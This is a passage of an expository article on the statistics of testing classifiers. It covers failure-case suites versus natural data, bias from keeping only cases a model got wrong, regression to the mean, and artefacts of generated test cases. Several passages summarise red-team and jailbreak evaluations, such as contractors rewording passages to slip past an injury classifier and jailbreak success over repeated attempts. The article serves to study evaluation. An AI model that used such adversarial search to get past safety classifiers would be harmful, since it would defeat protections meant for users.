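# Testing classifiers on generated failure cases and on natural data: sources of bias and held-out checks of fixes

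## What error rates on failure cases and on natural data measure

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Classifiers are used to filter spam, mark suspicious spots on X-rays, and catch dangerous requests to chatbots. Most modern classifiers learn from labelled examples, and nobody can tell from their code which inputs they will get wrong, so people test them. When testers notice a kind of input on which a classifier does badly, they usually write or generate more inputs of that kind, measure the error rate on them, change the classifier, and measure again. The classifier's error rate in use may be hundreds of times lower than its error rate on these inputs, but readers often confuse the two.

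### Thresholds, misses and failure modes

The following example, including its numbers, is invented and is used throughout. A messaging service runs a filter that should flag threats. The filter receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 10,000 are threats. It gives each message a score, which is higher the more the message resembles the threats in its training data, and flags every message that scores above a threshold set by the operator. A miss is a threat that the filter fails to flag, and the miss rate is the share of threats that it misses. A false alarm is a harmless message that the filter flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags.

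Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to catch story continuations in which a character gets hurt, and blocked everything that scored above roughly 0.2%. On 100,033 new story snippets, which they had not selected for injuries, each classifier missed only 2 or 3 of the 2,447 injurious ones but blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. This false-alarm rate was acceptable because a story generator can produce another continuation when one is blocked, and human raters found the continuations that passed about as good as unfiltered ones. It would not be acceptable in a messaging service, where it would mean blocking a quarter of ordinary conversation.

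Even a low false-alarm rate can also produce many false alarms when the thing sought is rare. With 990,000 harmless messages a day, each percentage point in the false-alarm rate adds 9,900 wrongly flagged messages, nearly as many as there are threats. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

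A failure mode is a describable kind of input on which the classifier errs more often than on other inputs. The invented filter's failure mode is veiled threats, such as "I know what time your daughter leaves school," which contains no violent word. Of the day's 10,000 threats, 400 are veiled. The filter misses 240 of these (60%) and 480 of the other 9,600 (5%), so its overall miss rate is 7.2%. Veiled threats are 4% of all threats but account for a third of the 720 misses.

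Testers partly choose where one failure mode ends and the next begins. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), which studies how long developers should go on testing before release, allows for a fixed list of categories or a looser rule, under which a failure counts as new if none of the existing fixes would deal with it. The filter's miss rate on veiled threats that mention a relative might be 80% or 30% depending on how the tester defines a veiled threat, so an error rate "on veiled threats" means little until the tester has written that definition down.

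### Why testers write their own cases

Testers could estimate the 60% from the veiled threats in natural data, meaning inputs drawn from those the classifier receives in use, without selection for difficulty. But a random sample of 10,000 messages contains four veiled threats on average, so testers would have to read about 1.25 million messages to gather 500. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) described the general problem. Averaging a model's performance over the members of a small group in a natural test set gives an unbiased estimate, but its variance grows as the group shrinks. Estimates are therefore least precise for small groups, where models also tend to be least consistent.

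Seeing a rare failure even once can take many draws. If failures occur at a rate p, the chance that n independent draws contain none is (1 − p)^n. Kaur (2026) uses this formula in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to calculate that a tester needs 299 draws before the chance of seeing no failures falls below 5% when the failure rate is 1%, and about 2,995 when it is 0.1%. The filter lets a veiled threat through in 0.024% of messages, so a tester would need about 12,500 draws to reach the same threshold.

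Estimating the rate takes even more samples. The relative standard error is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures seen, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which for the filter means reading more than 400,000 messages. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report the same scaling for language models, where the number of samples needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure probability. They find that when the failure rate is near 1 in 100,000, direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of sampled outputs, which would still contain only a handful of failures.

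OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The model fails on only a fraction of these messages. Because such cases are so rare, OpenAI wrote, it does not rely on measurements of real usage alone. It also tests on conversations that it selects because a model is likely to handle them badly.

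This kind of targeted testing is useful because failures cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that the failures of language models concentrate in certain regions of the input space, and its method deliberately samples those regions. A developer who asks a language model for 500 veiled threats does something similar, but more crudely. Each threat is a generated case, an input that a person, a template or a model produced to test the classifier, and together the 500 form a failure-case suite. Suppose the filter misses 450 of them, or 90%.

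That 90% is hard to interpret partly because people apply habits that suit ordinary software. Li and colleagues note that software testing typically aims to cover the possible inputs and outputs uniformly, whereas testers of AI systems want to cover the distribution of inputs that users will send after release. A bug in a payroll program needs fixing even if only an odd input triggers it, but everyone expects a classifier to make some errors, and the argument is about how many and what kind.

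### What a suite changes in the sum

Sort the inputs into kinds that do not overlap and that together cover everything. Then:

overall error = the sum, over all kinds, of (share of that kind) × (error within that kind)

For the filter's threats this is 0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.024 + 0.048 = 0.072, the miss rate of 7.2%. The identity holds for any classifier and any collection of inputs, natural or generated. If the same classifier has different error rates on two collections, the shares of the kinds differ or the error rates within the kinds do.

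A failure-case suite replaces the natural shares of veiled and plain threats with its own. If the developers had built a suite from natural threats, half of them veiled and half plain, the filter would have missed 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 32.5%. With veiled threats only, it would have missed 60%. Whoever chooses the mix can get any miss rate between 5% and 60% from the same filter. This does little harm by itself, since anyone who knows the natural shares can use them to reweight the miss rates, though finding those shares is a separate task.

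But the suite's 90% miss rate is higher than any mix of natural threats could give, and on 500 cases chance would move a rate of 60% by only a few points. The generated messages must therefore be harder for the filter than the veiled threats people really send. Perhaps the developers kept the drafts that got through, or perhaps the language model writes veiled threats differently from people. The suite has changed which veiled threats are tested as well as their share of all threats, so restoring the natural shares would give a miss rate of 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 8.4%, when the true rate is 7.2%. The error is much larger for veiled threats alone, with an estimate of 360 missed a day when the true number is 240.

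Some methods can oversample difficult inputs and still recover the true error rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* does this by sampling from a known distribution and weighting each result by how likely the input was under the original distribution. Nobody knows the corresponding weights for messages that an employee or a chatbot made up. van Breugel and colleagues also proposed generated data, as a remedy for small groups, but they trained their generator to imitate the natural test set. They still warned that an imperfect generator can add noise. Suites built to find failures are not usually designed to imitate natural data.

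A test set can also understate the failure rate in use. A suite of plain threats would show a miss rate of 5% and would not reveal the classifier's trouble with veiled ones. In the extreme case Kaur describes, the inputs on which a system does harm could be almost absent from the test set but make up almost all of the system's inputs in use. A test with no failures therefore sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use, unless the tester has reason to think that the distributions of inputs in the test and in use are related.

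### Four numbers and three questions

People discussing classifier failures often confuse four numbers: the error rate on the suite, the error rate within the mode on natural data, the natural failure frequency (failures of a given kind per natural input), and the number of failures found per attempt. These have different denominators, which the table lists along with the overall miss rate.

| Number | Counted out of | In the invented example |
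|---|---|---|
| Error on the suite | 500 generated veiled threats | 450 missed, 90% |
| Error within the mode | 400 natural veiled threats | 240 missed, 60% |
| Overall miss rate | 10,000 natural threats of all kinds | 720 missed, 7.2% |
| Natural failure frequency | 1,000,000 natural messages | 240 per million |
| Failures found per attempt | everything that a searcher tried | unknown |

The natural failure frequency is the prevalence of the failure mode times the error rate within it. Veiled threats are 0.04% of all messages, and the classifier gets 60% of them wrong, so these failures make up 0.0004 × 0.60 = 0.00024 of all messages, or 240 per million.

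OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) allows a comparison on real data for a language model's handling of harassment. OpenAI built one test set around difficult conversations that its existing models had not yet handled well. GPT-5.5 gave an acceptable answer in 82.2% of them, a failure rate of 17.8%. For conversations representative of recent traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate the harassment policy before any other safeguard took effect. The first rate is more than 300 times the second, but this ratio does not measure how much harder the difficult conversations are than natural ones about harassment. The 0.056% is a natural failure frequency, calculated over all turns, including those that have nothing to do with harassment. Converting it into an error rate within the mode would require the share of turns in which harassment is at issue. OpenAI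 also calls its estimation method experimental and says that the estimates sometimes have significant biases.

Which error rate matters depends on whether someone wants to know if a failure can happen at all, how often it happens in ordinary use, or how hard it is for a determined searcher to cause. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, observe that the usual pre-release evaluations mix two purposes: stress-testing a model in situations that users will hardly ever create, and finding out which misbehaviours will occur and how often. For the second purpose, they take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves.

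A single confirmed miss shows that the failure can happen, so a suite on which the filter misses 9% of cases is as good for that purpose as one on which it misses 90%. A high miss rate also leaves room to measure improvement, and OpenAI deliberately makes its hard test sets difficult enough that models do not yet score near the top.

Natural data is needed to measure how often the failure happens in ordinary use, and different people need different figures from it. A moderation team that wants to know how many veiled threats reach their targets needs the 240 a day. Someone who receives such threats will find the 60% more useful, because it is the chance that the filter lets the next one through. A company comparing two filters would start with the 7.2% and the false-alarm rate, and none of the three can use the 90% directly.

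Measuring how hard failures are to find requires a count of the attempts or hours spent searching, which test suites seldom include. The 500 veiled threats could be everything the developers generated or what remained of 20,000 drafts. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022), an early search of this kind, needed hundreds to thousands of calls to an image generator and an image classifier to find a single failure. A count of attempts also needs a definition of an attempt. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial because the probes are not independent.

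In the work on injurious stories, the time needed to find a failure doubled while the measured miss rate on the random sample stayed the same. Ziegler and colleagues paid contractors to write injurious passages that the classifier would pass as safe. Each classifier missed 100% of the passages written against it, because the contractors' tool accepted only passages that the classifier missed, so the informative figure was the time per success. With a tool that suggested word changes, contractors took 13 minutes on average to defeat the original classifier and 26 minutes to defeat one trained on earlier attacks. On the random sample, both classifiers missed 2 of 2,447. Two misses are too few to rule out a modest change in the natural miss rate, and the researchers called random sampling a very expensive way to measure such reliable classifiers.

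More recent reports state the searcher's budget. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals, and gives the model's success rate as a function of the number of attempts, n. The model succeeds only if it withstands all n attempts. If each attempt worked 1% of the time, independently of the others, a model would withstand a single attempt 99% of the time but a series of 100 only 37% of the time. An attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed more often.

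Ordinary use also includes searchers. *SCARCE* (2026) treats the users of a language model as one large population with a small adversarial fraction and asks how likely a policy violation is per turn across all of them. In the invented example, veiled threats might rise from 4% to 20% of all threats if users learned that veiled wording often gets past the filter. If the miss rate for each kind of threat stayed the same, the overall miss rate would more than double, to 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 16%, without any change to the filter. The figure of 240 per million depends on both the filter and its users, so it can go out of date when either changes.

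### Severity

None of these numbers measures how bad each failure is. The filter misses 480 plain threats and 240 veiled ones, but the veiled threats could do more damage if the people who write them more often mean them. Ziegler and colleagues chose stories that describe injuries as a harmless stand-in for settings in which one failure would be a catastrophe. In such settings, a failure frequency of one in ten million on natural data may still be too high, and a suite of generated cases that proves the failure is possible may be reason enough to act.

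Tests must also provide more evidence of safety when failures would be more severe. Kaur considers a regulator who judges releasing an unsafe model to be 100 times as bad as delaying release unnecessarily, and who initially thinks the harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. To justify release, the regulator needs 915 independent trials with no harmful outputs. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the regulator needs 92,097.

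## Bias from keeping the cases a model got wrong

A common way to build a failure-case suite is to run a classifier, called the target model, on proposed inputs and keep only the ones it gets wrong. As with the passages that contractors wrote against the injury classifiers, the target model's error rate on the finished suite is 100% by construction, whether it fails on half of all proposed inputs or on one in 10,000.

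*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses such a search to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A language model plans a picture that contradicts everyday expectations, such as a chair with five legs, and an image generator produces it. The target model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, answers a question about the picture, and the pipeline keeps the question only if the answer is wrong. People then check the remaining questions, because the picture or the answer key may be wrong instead. Gemini averaged 22.3% on the final 1,000 questions, compared with 60.3% to 90.0% on five older benchmarks. Lan and colleagues attribute the low score partly to using Gemini as the filter. The score may have stayed above zero because reviewers could repair a picture or rewrite a question after Gemini had failed on it.

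Test cases may therefore have been chosen because a model got them wrong, even if the classifier being tested gets some of them right. The hypothetical filter's 90% could come from a set of drafts that an earlier version of the filter had missed.

### Comparing models on one model's failures

Suppose developers run two versions of a classifier on the same 1,000 candidate inputs. The old version gets 100 wrong and the new one gets 120 wrong, including 60 that the old version also got wrong. If the developers keep only the old version's failures as a test set, the old version has an error rate of 100% on it and the new one 60%. The new version looks 40 points better, although it makes more mistakes overall, because the test set includes the 40 inputs it fixed but leaves out the 60 it newly got wrong.

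The original model's error rate on the kept cases is 100%, so a new version can't do worse on them, and even a harmful change will look like an improvement or no change. The 60% measures how much the two versions' errors overlap, not how often the new version errs overall.

Real model updates fix some answers and break others. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions to two versions of a small language model, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, ten times each. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, but 11.0% of the questions improved and 10.3% got worse by more than measurement noise could explain. He then excluded the questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Among the remaining questions that the old version had answered correctly at most twice in ten tries, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those it had answered correctly at least eight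 times, 105 got worse and none improved. A tester who had kept only the old version's failures would therefore have seen most of the improvements and almost none of the declines.

Comparisons between unrelated models are also biased, by an amount that depends on how similar their errors are. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early example of such a test set, ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 photographs found online in 200 categories. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard photographs of these categories. The researchers downloaded images by their user-supplied tags and ran two copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ten crops of each. They deleted an image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413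 images, and 8,925 remained after this filtering. Limiting how often the same confusion could appear left 1,452, from which they picked 80 by hand.

A classifier's score on ImageNet-A depends on how good it is and on how closely its errors resemble those of a ResNet-50. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% right, and the much deeper ResNet-152 got 6.1%. Res2Net-50, which uses a different kind of building block, got 14.59%, and DeiT-base, which has an altogether different design, got 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were a promising path to robustness. Some of the gap could instead come from how much the models differ from ResNet-50, and results on ImageNet-A alone cannot separate the two explanations. Being different did not always help, since DenseNet-121 also differs in design from ResNet-50 and was not used in the filtering, but got only about 2% right.

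Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how the choice of target model affects rankings on four English-language test sets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense. The researchers filtered each set against 18 language models in turn, then scored separately trained copies of all 18 on every filtered version.

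Their filter was a modified form of an algorithm called AFLite, which filters examples using many weak classifiers instead of a single answer from the target model. The researchers first give the target model a little training on the task and extract its internal representation of each example. The algorithm then trains each weak classifier on the representations from a different random part of the training data. It removes a test example as too easy if enough of the classifiers label it correctly, then repeats the process on the remaining examples.

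Filtering with a stronger target model left a harder test set. Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none exceeded 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also changed with the filter. Nearly every model fell several places when Phang and colleagues filtered with the same base model they were scoring, except the weakest models, which had no room to fall. No model rose.

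Chance may explain part of the reshuffling. Under the strongest filters, all the models scored between 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI, where guessing gives about 33%, so a few lucky answers could change their order. Phang and colleagues offer this as an alternative to the view that filtered sets are unreliable for comparing models. But chance alone should have raised some models on sets filtered by their own base model, and none rose.

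They also looked at test sets that people had written to fool a model. For ANLI, crowdworkers wrote sentence pairs in three rounds, targeting BERT-Large in round one and RoBERTa-Large in rounds two and three. In the later rounds, most models did about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse. A model that merely finds the questions difficult should still do about as well as guessing, so a lower score suggests that the questions match that model's particular mistakes.

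Phang and colleagues did not draw strong conclusions from the written sets. Such sets are expensive to produce, so few exist, and writers had targeted only two of the 18 models. Most of the 18 also belonged to one broad type, and the largest had 1.5 billion parameters, so the results don't establish the size of the effect in today's much larger models.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky and Gureeva, 2025) reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, without changing their meaning. Some rewordings hurt one chosen model's performance but had little effect on others, which was enough to change the models' relative ranking. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) uses language models to generate tests of whether code is secure. It built 40 further scenarios with an entirely different set of models, and the two versions ranked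 models almost identically, with a correlation above 0.9. Models showed no systematic bias on scenarios they had helped to make. But helping to make a scenario links a model to it less closely than having failed it does, so this result is only weak evidence about filters that keep only failures.

In the picture test by Lan and colleagues, the target model, Gemini, came fourth of six. The other five scored between 17.8% and 31.3%. Gemini might be the fourth best at such pictures, or it might be better and rank lower because the filter removed the candidates it got right. Finding out would require scoring all six models on the removed candidates.

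### Regression to the mean

Even comparing a model with itself can mislead if its errors are partly random. Language models usually choose words with some randomness, so a model can get a question wrong once and right the next time. An ordinary classifier always gives the same message the same score, but its training involves random choices. Retraining it with a different seed, the number that fixes those choices, will move some messages' scores across the threshold.

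A tester runs a model on 1,000 cases. The model fails at random, with probability 0.9 on each of 500 hard cases and 0.1 on each of 500 easy ones. On average, it fails on 450 hard cases and 50 easy ones, and the tester keeps these 500. When the tester runs the same model on them again without fixing anything, it fails on average on 0.9 × 450 + 0.1 × 50 = 410 of them, or 82%. This looks like an improvement of 18 points, because the model failed on all 500 in the first run.

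The whole improvement comes from selection. The model failed on some of the kept cases by chance in the first run, and it is unlikely to fail on all of those again. This is called regression to the mean. The reverse happens among the 500 discarded cases, where the model failed on none in the first run and now fails on 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 450 = 90. Over all 1,000 cases, it fails about 500 times in each run.

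More generally, let p be the probability that the model fails on a given case. The expected failure rate when the tester reruns the kept cases is:

rerun failure rate = (average of p² over all candidates) / (average of p over all candidates)

In the example this is 0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82. If the model always fails on some cases and never on the others, the formula gives 100% and there is no drop. If it fails on every candidate with probability 0.01, a tester who tries enough candidates can collect 500 failures, and about 495 of them will seem fixed on the next run even if the model hasn't changed. The false improvement is therefore largest when the search collects cases that the model rarely gets wrong.

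The failure rate drops only once. On a third run of the same 500 cases, the model would again fail on about 82%, because nobody used the second run to select cases.

This bias affected *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), an exam of 2,500 very hard academic questions. An exact-answer question could go to human reviewers only if several leading language models all got it wrong, while for a multiple-choice question one model could be right. Four of these models later took the finished exam and scored 2.7% (GPT-4o), 4.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 4.6% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 8.0% (o1). Phan and colleagues attributed these nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers, including lucky guesses, and warned that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The allowance for multiple-choice questions probably also explains some of the correct answers.

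Cacioli likewise attributes part of the one-sided movement between the Llama versions to regression toward the mean. He argues that this cannot be the only cause, because the losses clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics, while a new version of Qwen got worse at law.

### Correcting for the selection

The easiest remedy is to record every attempt, including those the classifier got right, so that the miss rate can be calculated. If 500 misses came from 625 drafts, the rate is 80%, but if they came from 20,000, it is only 2.5%. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models got about 13,000 wrong, or fewer than one in five. These rates apply only to the cases the searchers proposed.

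A full record also lets developers run a new version on the cases the old one got right and see which ones it gets wrong. They can safely drop the cases both versions got right, since these add nothing to either version's error count. In the earlier example, that would leave 160 of the 1,000 inputs. The old version fails on 100 of these (62.5%) and the new one on 120 (75%), which correctly shows that the new version is worse.

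When a model's output is random, developers should also rerun the old version on the same cases and with the same settings as the new one. In the regression example, the old version fails on 82% of the kept cases when rerun, so a fixed version that fails on 70% has improved by 12 points, not by 30 points from the original 100%. One run of each version still doesn't reliably show which individual cases changed. Cacioli compared single answers from the two Llama versions and flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them had not reliably changed over ten runs. The comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. He estimates that three runs per question would be enough for fairly reliable scores.

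A fair comparison between different models should use cases selected with a model outside the comparison, or with several models. Rerunning does not make such a comparison fair. Lan and colleagues tried two methods for improving visual accuracy on Qwen 3.5 27B, which played no part in their filtering. Its average score fell from 23.0% to 19.5% with one method and to 16.8% with the other. Because the questions were not selected for Qwen's errors, its starting score was not artificially low, so this comparison is much easier to trust than the same one on Gemini would be. A close relative of the target model would have been a worse choice, given what Phang and colleagues found about models that share a base.

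With several selectors, the bias depends on how their results are combined. If an item is kept only when every selector fails it, as for most questions in Humanity's Last Exam, all the selectors start with scores near zero, but models released later do not. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) considers less strict rules. It runs a panel of models on each item several times and keeps the item if the average pass rate falls within a window, such as 10% to 90%, so a single failure doesn't decide whether the item is kept. The narrowest windows left too few items to be useful. Phang and colleagues had also suggested combining target models, but noted that this would cost much more and would not stop the filter from favouring items on which human annotators disagree.

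Developers can also select whole tasks instead of single questions. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) revised each of 23 reasoning tasks until two reference models both scored below 70% on it. Luck largely averages out over a task of 200 questions, so a rerun should change the score very little. The reference models may still be at a disadvantage, because the researchers sometimes studied how a model solved a task and then changed the task to block that method. For example, one model had been evaluating long logical expressions by running them as Python code, so the new version included statements in ordinary language.

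If a classifier's outputs are fixed, rerunning the old version on its own failures will always give a 100% error rate, so the developers need to retrain it without the fix, changing only the seed, and use the result as the baseline. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that models trained with different seeds can behave differently on the same tests, so some old failures will disappear after any retraining. The baseline should match the fixed version in everything else, including the amount of training, and several seeds are better than one because the baseline's results vary with the seed. This baseline will not correct for the separate bias from picking the best of many fixes on the same cases.

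Hendrycks and colleagues had such a baseline in their newly trained ResNet-50, which scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A. The networks used to filter the images score zero by construction. Training a ResNet-50 on images restyled to look like paintings gave a score of 2.30%, which would look like a modest success compared with zero but is only 0.13 points above the baseline. CutMix, which pastes parts of one training image into another, reached 7.3%, about five points above the baseline.

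### What a selected suite is good for

Keeping only failures makes sense when the goal is to find them. A developer who wants to know why the message filter misses veiled threats will learn more from 500 misses than from 500 messages it mostly handled correctly. The misses may also be useful for training, though that is a separate question from measurement. Other models often fail on the same cases. For example, DenseNet-121 gets only 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A.

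*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) shows how to report results from such a suite. The paper tests automated judges of educational AI systems on 570 severe failures. The researchers chose the types of failure in advance, then prompted language models to produce examples or wrote them by hand. They ask readers to treat the share of failures a judge catches as "coverage on this obvious-failure slice, not as population recall", meaning that it does not estimate the share the judge would catch in use.

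This defence of selected suites holds if people use them only to find and study failures, but the scores tend to end up in rankings. Lan and colleagues caution that their average is not a general ranking of models' abilities, yet they present the six models in numbered order. A reader who sees only the chart will take it for a general ranking.

A suite of kept failures gives more trustworthy evidence that a fix failed than that it worked. If a new version still fails on nearly all the cases, selection cannot explain the result, because it makes every new version look better than the old one. Wrong labels could explain it, however, because a search for failures also collects questions with wrong answer keys, which a perfect model would fail. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that eight leading models gained 7 to 10 points on average on a checked and corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam.

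## Bias from the way cases are generated and labelled

A full record of attempts removes the bias that comes from keeping only failures, but the attempts may still differ from natural data, and some of their labels may be wrong.

### Cases that are too typical

A language model asked for 500 veiled threats will mostly write ones that any reader would recognise. Language models tend to reproduce common patterns from their training data, whereas people who send real threats misspell words, allude to private events and break off halfway. A classifier that has also learned from common examples will handle the generated cases better than natural ones, so testing it on generated cases will understate its error rate.

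Generated tests do not always overstate failure, as *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* shows. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used Imagen, an image generator, to make pictures of three classes from plain prompts such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". A captioning model described the images that the classifier got wrong, and they added phrases from these descriptions to the prompts to see which raised the failure rate. They also reported the failure rates on ImageNet's test photographs for comparison.

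| Class | Generated, plain prompt | Generated, with added phrase | ImageNet test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | 0.64% (green background) | 16% |
| Fly | 0.48% | 4.11% (on a flower) | 8% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 6.31% (in a net) | 18% |

The classifier failed 17 to 145 times as often on the photographs as on images from the plain prompts. The generated images were easier than ordinary photographs even when the prompts included phrases chosen because they caused failures. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator's images may be "more canonical and conservative". ImageNet's public test set has 50 photographs per class, so the percentages for photographs probably represent only 8, 4 and 9 mistakes, and some of those could be errors in ImageNet's labels. But the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate on fly photographs would still be about 2%,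 four times the rate on generated images.

The error rate on generated cases depends on the generator as well as the classifier. With the same plain prompt, the classifier recognised only 18 of 30 flies generated by DALL·E 2, a failure rate of 40%, compared with 0.48% for the other generator, although the two counts may define failure slightly differently.

A suite may be too easy if the classifier is nearly always right on it while users keep reporting failures of the same kind. Asking the generator for harder cases may not help. Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, had language models predict the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. All the models were poor at identifying the hard questions, and GPT 5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. Questions that are hard for people are not always hard for a classifier,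 but a model that misjudges difficulty this badly is unlikely to produce hard cases reliably.

Giving the generator real material seems to work better. In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated questions about medical advice and self-harm from a detailed tree of topics and from published documents about real harms. Four language models failed on these more often than on generic generated questions, and up to five times as often as on questions people had written. None of these sets was a sample of what users send, so the comparison doesn't show which is closest to natural data. For the message filter, developers could give the generator a few dozen real veiled threats, with the names removed, and ask for variations on each.

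### Cases that nobody would send

A test suite built by a generator that searches for failures can overstate the error rate, because the easiest way to make a classifier fail may be to give it inputs it will never receive in use.

Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, compared four tools that produce test images. They started from images that a classifier got right, then measured how often each tool's versions made it fail and, using a score designed to approximate human perception, how different those versions looked from the originals. On ImageNet, a tool called SinVAD made the classifier fail on 100% of its images, but these included invalid ones, such as plain black images, and failures on those are not defects that need fixing.

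Mzoughi and colleagues report that tools that fooled the classifier more often generally produced less natural images. On ImageNet, DeepHunter's images looked most like the originals, with a difference score of 0.22, and 2.27% of them fooled the classifier. The figures were 0.30 and 32% for AdvGAN, 0.44 and 42.6% for DeepFault, and 0.94 and 100% for SinVAD. The pattern did not hold on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, where AdvGAN had both the highest success rate (99.1%) and the lowest difference score. The score is also an imperfect measure of naturalness, because a photograph of a different dog would get a high difference score even if it were perfectly natural.

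In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) asked crowdworkers whether messages meant to fool a hate-speech classifier read as if a person could have written them. TextFooler, which replaces important words with others of similar meaning, fooled the classifier with 69% of its messages, and workers judged 53% of its messages natural. The most natural version of the researchers' own generator had 73% of its messages judged natural but fooled the classifier with only 21%. Odd wording did not guarantee success, since HotFlip had only 27% of its messages judged natural and fooled the classifier with 30%.

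Testers can have reviewers remove unnatural cases, as long as the reviewers don't know which ones the classifier got wrong. Otherwise, they may be quicker to reject a case that makes the classifier look bad. Reviewers should keep odd inputs that users actually send, such as threats with letters replaced by symbols to get past the filter.

### Narrow coverage and near-duplicates

Even realistic cases may cover only part of a failure mode. If every generated veiled threat mentions a relative, the suite doesn't test threats that mention a workplace or a pet. Results on the suite can then overstate or understate the classifier's performance on veiled threats, depending on whether the missing cases are harder or easier than the ones included.

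Generators leave out some kinds of input and produce too many of others. Wiles and colleagues found that 9 of 100 crayfish generated by Imagen were blue, compared with an estimated 1 in 10,000 in nature. Their automatic search also found that the classifier failed on some generated Persian cats on a green background (0.64%), but missed its more frequent failures on those walking in snow (8.15%).

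Templates narrow coverage further. In *SynthEval*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) made 4,814 test sentences by filling the gaps in a single pattern, "I thought this [noun] was [negative adjective]. But I was wrong". All of them should have been classified as positive, but one classifier got 3,731 (77.5%) wrong. Despite their number, these sentences all have the same structure. On other templates, a smaller classifier almost always correctly classified sentences like "This book is not awful" but always misclassified ones like "It isn't true that this book isn't nice". A tester could therefore report almost any error rate for "negation" by choosing among such templates.

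Survey statisticians have a correction for samples that come in clusters, called the design effect. If each template produces m cases, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases from the same template, then:

effective number of cases = total cases / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the 500 veiled threats came from 10 templates with 50 cases each, and ρ is 0.6, they carry about as much information as 16 independent cases. The standard error of the 90% miss rate is then about 7 percentage points instead of 1.3.

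If most templates have error rates close to 0% or 100%, ρ is high and more cases from the same templates will add little. Testers should report the error rate for each template and write new templates before producing more cases from old ones. They also need to record which template each case came from, because this affects how they can later split the suite into training and test cases.

### Marks that give away the label

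Generated text often has recognisable patterns. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for harmful prompts, lists uniform grammar, overly explicit wording and a style unlike real traffic. The language model that wrote its prompts also tended to make them about one length category longer than requested. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) likewise found that language models wrote longer search queries than people did.

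These habits distort results most when one class is generated and the other is natural. Suppose developers test the filter on 500 generated threats and 500 ordinary messages from users. A filter that flagged every long, neatly punctuated message could do well on both halves without recognising any threats. It would then miss a much higher share of natural threats than of generated ones. If the filter had instead learned that tidy prose is usually harmless, the test would overstate its miss rate on natural threats.

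*Fence* (2026), also about safety classifiers, includes a prompt that asks a language model to decide which of two samples is real and safe and which is synthetic and harmful, so the source always determines the label. The suggested clues include generic wording, unnatural coherence and technical terms used without understanding. These may reveal that a machine wrote the text, but they have nothing to do with whether it is harmful.

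Testers can detect such marks by training a simple model to predict the label from length, punctuation and common words such as "the". If this model does much better than guessing, the classifier could be using the same shortcuts. *HaloGuard 1.0* reduces the problem by basing both harmful and harmless prompts on real text, so the two classes have similar styles.

### Wrong and disputable labels

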